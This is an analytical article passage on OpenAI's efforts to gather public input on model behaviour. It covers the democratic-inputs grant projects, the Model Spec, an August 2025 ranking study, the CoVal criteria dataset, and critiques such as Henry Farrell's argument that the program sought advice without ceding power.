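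Moats and Ganguly argue that organizers can reach many people and still treat them with care, and that keeping a meeting small doesn't guarantee considerate treatment. Deliberation at Scale is a good example, because it can run any number of small video calls at once. Rappler's experience is less encouraging, because it needed an AI moderator to expand its discussions and participants liked the AI less than a human moderator.

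Ubuntu-AI is the clear exception to the assumption of a single general model. Moats and Ganguly would like more projects like it, which start from a particular task and data that a community has agreed to provide. A model built this way could suit its users much better than a slightly adjusted ChatGPT. But OpenAI would still have to choose default answers for everyone who uses the general model, and a separate model for artists wouldn't help with that.

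Any single form of participation favors some people over others. The reviewers point out that at British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, the rules of evidence sidelined activists whose objections were about economics rather than safety. Inclusive.AI tested several voting schemes and found that people who trusted AI more also tended to rate the voting more highly, with correlations of around 0.3. Moats and Ganguly suggest that people who distrust AI may need human moderators. Rappler had already offered both human and AI moderators, on the hypothesis that one format would not suit everyone. Combining the results of different formats is difficult, and the Ubuntu-AI team has proposed a "fractal" arrangement in which local discussions, each in its own form, feed into a central one.

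Case Law was the main exception to the search for abstract principles, because it collected judgments on particular requests. Carl Miller of Recursive Public told the reviewers that principles are good for starting a discussion but poor for making policy. Another team said OpenAI had preferred statements of what an AI should or shouldn't do, although the teams generally described the company as hands-off.

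Moats and Ganguly would also ask people about problems, and they tried this with a small group of teachers in Kolkata. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected them to object to foreign examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox. The teachers didn't mind these, but they worried that if teachers across the country used the same tool, students would learn to predict the questions. One informal session proves little about public opinion, but it shows how questions fixed in advance, as they were in most of the ten projects, can miss what participants care about.

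Recursive Public's map of opinions is a weak example of a departure from consensus, although the reviewers cite it as one and say it keeps disagreement in view. Devine and colleagues included only the 250 of 389 statements on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, so the map left out the sharpest disagreements. Generative Social Choice departed further from consensus by producing a list of differing positions. Recursive Public's better contribution was the meeting in Taiwan, where people started from the online results and argued about what remained unsettled.

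Moats and Ganguly name only Inclusive.AI as seeking out groups that get too little attention in a representative sample. Ubuntu-AI also did this by working with African artists, and Devine and colleagues defend unrepresentative groups on principle. vTaiwan traditionally tries to get the relevant "voices in the room", and its Uber consultation included Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. This approach makes sense when participants have a stake in the outcome and someone is ready to act on it, as Taiwan's parliament traditionally was for vTaiwan. The Recursive Public pilot had no decision of this kind to make. It recruited its international group largely through newsletters, social media and professional contacts, and the group was about 65% male and 52% British. For a follow-up, the team recommended bringing a few chosen communities together around one concrete decision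 by an AI company and giving them some power over it.

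## Did the public gain any say over OpenAI's models?

In January 2024, OpenAI asked its new Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it in OpenAI's models. The team was also to keep working with the grant teams and outside advisers, and to run pilots that used the grant prototypes to steer models. OpenAI hoped to start combining the prototypes with its own research within months.

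Eloundou and Lee were the team's only members when VentureBeat interviewed them that month, though they hoped to hire a research engineer and a research scientist. Eloundou admitted that many people would call their goal a moonshot. Lee compared it to democracy, which takes continual effort and is never finished.

### The Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. This gave public input a specific text to change. The draft drew on documents the company already used and its experience designing model behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described it as a complement to the collective alignment work.

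The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, but a user can override a default, such as the one against abuse, by asking the model to make fun of them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the rules or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback but have no vote.

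The first sign that organized public input had reached the Model Spec came with its February 2025 version. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but said they had led to some modifications. It did not say which ones, so outsiders could not judge how much the pilots had mattered.

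### The August 2025 study

OpenAI described its next study in much more detail. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants did not read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 possible user requests, which OpenAI had selected because people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. One was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four answers to each request. A model had written three of them to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants then explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer, and could add their own.

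OpenAI also gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the ranker. One line of the Spec says the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and two careful readers following it could rank the same answers differently. GPT-5 Thinking had also already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged both problems. It reported no test of the ranker without the Spec, which would have shown how much of the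 agreement the Spec accounted for.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but the manual method could not scale to a million people because no researcher could read all their responses.

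OpenAI staff reviewed the resulting proposals internally, weighing them against product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks that didn't show up in the data. The higher a rule stood in the Spec's order of authority, the less likely staff were to accept a proposal about it. OpenAI did not take the proposals back to the participants, whereas in Collective Dialogues about 1,000 people had voted on the finished policy.

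### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It published the next version of the Spec on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credited "a Collective Alignment process" with several improvements but did not list them.

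The details of three proposals come from two secondary summaries of the study. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI services vendor OwnYourAI, gives the old and new wording of one proposal that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The new wording appears in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Under it, an assistant may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but may not write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

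Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI both report that OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting, and postponed the erotica proposal until it had done more research and product work. The October Spec still barred tailored persuasion and allowed erotica only in special contexts, such as scientific or artistic ones.

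OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored persuasion. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may offer general arguments for the rival but may not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who ranks answers to a single request sees a willing user and a helpful reply, but not a campaign that sends out a hundred thousand such messages. OpenAI made much the same point about its own data. But this limitation is also a reason to consult people differently, since a group that had heard about the risk and discussed it might have reached another conclusion.

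On erotica, participants pushed in a direction OpenAI already favored. The Spec says that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first draft in May 2024, and that the company was exploring how to offer one. The political clarification spelled out something the old text already largely allowed. Participants therefore didn't move OpenAI to a new position in any of the three documented cases, though the unlisted September changes may include a case where they did.

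Later versions of the Spec dealt with other matters. The October 2025 update added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant, and the December update added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The release notes for these three updates don't credit any changes to public input, though the notes are short. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that many changes since the first draft had come from public feedback, through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic inputs. It did not say how many came from each source.

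Changing the Spec also does not by itself change the models. OpenAI tries to write the document up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and it admits that training can lag behind or teach something unintended. It reported no test comparing a model's behavior before and after the changes that came out of the August study.

### CoVal

In January 2026 OpenAI published a dataset built from the criteria that the August participants had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. For each request, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After the team removed unusable material, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

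Some of the criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. A language model helped select them, and humans reviewed them.

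To score an answer with the full version, the team adds up a contribution from each criterion that the answer meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

It then divides the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. In a hypothetical example, a ready-made criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes 6 × 2 = 12, while a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so one person's high rating of their own criterion can count for nearly as much as the ratings of 16 people.

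The team tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests. It recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, to rank three answers to each request: the earlier favorite, a rewrite that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. Because individuals disagree, no single score can predict everyone's preferences. A model tuned to these criteria would match the average participant more reliably than it would match any particular user.

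Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version can also favor the majority's values. In one request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but doesn't say what those beliefs are. Under the four criteria, the assistant should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The chat version of GPT-5 received credit for meeting both requirements, although its suggested wording left a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief.

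Hitzig and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove an answer is good, and they offer CoVal mainly as a research and diagnostic tool. They do not report that OpenAI trained any released model on it. CoVal benefits the public by letting outsiders check OpenAI's models against criteria that OpenAI did not write alone.

### The prototypes and the team

CoVal collects judgments about particular requests, as Case Law did, and looks for the reasons behind people's preferences, as Democratic Fine-Tuning did. But Hitzig and colleagues do not credit either project, and OpenAI did not mention the prototypes when it described the 2025 pilots and the August study. OpenAI did not report in any of these accounts that any of the ten projects had helped steer a released model.

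It is unclear whether Collective Alignment still exists as a separate team. Eloundou worked on both the August study and CoVal, but Lee is not named on either. In a conversation archived on the transcript site SayIt, Lee described the team's work as adapting models to different places and contexts. By August 2025 OpenAI was calling collective alignment a research effort, and in March 2026 the company listed it among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

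In July 2026, OpenAI folded safety back into its research division, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Those who left included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, whom OpenAI had thanked in the August study, and Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, who had commented on CoVal. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* is about a different group, which promoted the company's stated mission.

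### Measured against OpenAI's own definition

The August study is the most complete example of OpenAI's own public-input process, but it only partly meets the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process.

| 2023 definition | August 2025 study |
|---|---|
| A broadly representative group | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, all able to read English |
| Exchange of opinions and deliberation | None; each person ranked answers alone |
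| A decision by a transparent method | OpenAI's internal review decided; the company released the participants' data and summarized its reasons |

Discussion might have changed the result. OpenAI noted, for example, that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant. The company's own staff also had an advantage in the second row. According to OpenAI, its employees often reach real consensus on the Spec once they write the tradeoffs down precisely enough to argue about them. This is close to what the 2023 call meant by deliberation, but it took place among employees.

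### Advice and power

The political scientist Henry Farrell thought the program was misconceived from the start. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, published in Programmable Mutter just after Hollywood's actors settled their 2023 strike, he argued that OpenAI wanted democracy without the politics. In his view, the company sought advice it could ignore, on awkward questions that it would rather not answer itself and that did not threaten its profits, such as how to portray public figures.

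Farrell also objected to the assumption that citizens already know what they want and only need a better way to express it. He argued that on most policies, people have no clear preference until a union, party or other group helps them work out their interests and then fights for them. He borrowed the economist J. K. Galbraith's term "countervailing power" for organizations strong enough to resist those who would otherwise dominate. His example was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which, by his account, forced studios to give up their expectation of permanent rights to AI likenesses of actors after months of strike action. Farrell expected that victory to do more to democratize AI than any number of OpenAI grants, though he thought the grants might produce useful research.

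Later events support much of this. OpenAI chose the requests in the August study and made the final decision on every proposal. The study tested principles in the Spec that OpenAI considered open to disagreement, and it did not cover whether to release a model or who should share in the profits. The three documented proposals are consistent with Farrell's view that a company will take advice when it is convenient.

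The comparison with the actors is less helpful for model behavior. The actors could withhold work that the studios needed, and they shared an interest in their pay and likenesses. Chatbot users have no comparable organization, and they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion or a political candidate. Even a strong union of users would need a way to settle those disagreements, and the methods that the ten teams tested could help. Bargaining seems better suited to the questions that OpenAI kept out of the program, such as how to distribute AI's benefits.

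OpenAI said in August 2025 that a key goal of the work was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models, so it is reasonable to consider whether the work was participation washing. In the company's favor, it published its data and limitations, said that it had set some proposals aside, and warned that a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough. It also released criteria on which its own models could score badly, which a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do. Despite this openness, OpenAI gave participants no control over the outcome.

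Some people connected with the program work on stronger forms of participation, including Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who advised it. Eloundou told VentureBeat that the new team had also approached researchers involved in citizens' assemblies, which she considered the closest modern parallel to the team's work. An assembly on tailored political persuasion could have questioned specialists about mass targeting before recommending a rule. The public's advice would then have been better informed, but OpenAI could still have ignored it unless it had promised beforehand to follow it.

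Aviv Ovadya, who also advised the program, later worked with colleagues on the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much authority an organization has given to a democratic process. The August study ranks low on this scale because public input informed the decisions but OpenAI still made all of them. The scale is useful here because OpenAI could hand over authority in stages. For example, it could keep its hard safety rules and let a well-informed public panel make a binding decision about a single default, such as how an assistant handles a disputed political question.

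Moats and Ganguly doubt that a company should organize public involvement in AI. They accept that the grants were a pilot and that OpenAI has to make a profit, which may rule out more ambitious kinds of participation. They therefore want governments and communities to set up their own processes, so that public involvement does not depend on AI companies alone. The organizers could then choose their own questions, including the ones OpenAI left out. But they could change what ChatGPT says only if OpenAI agreed or they had the legal power to compel it.
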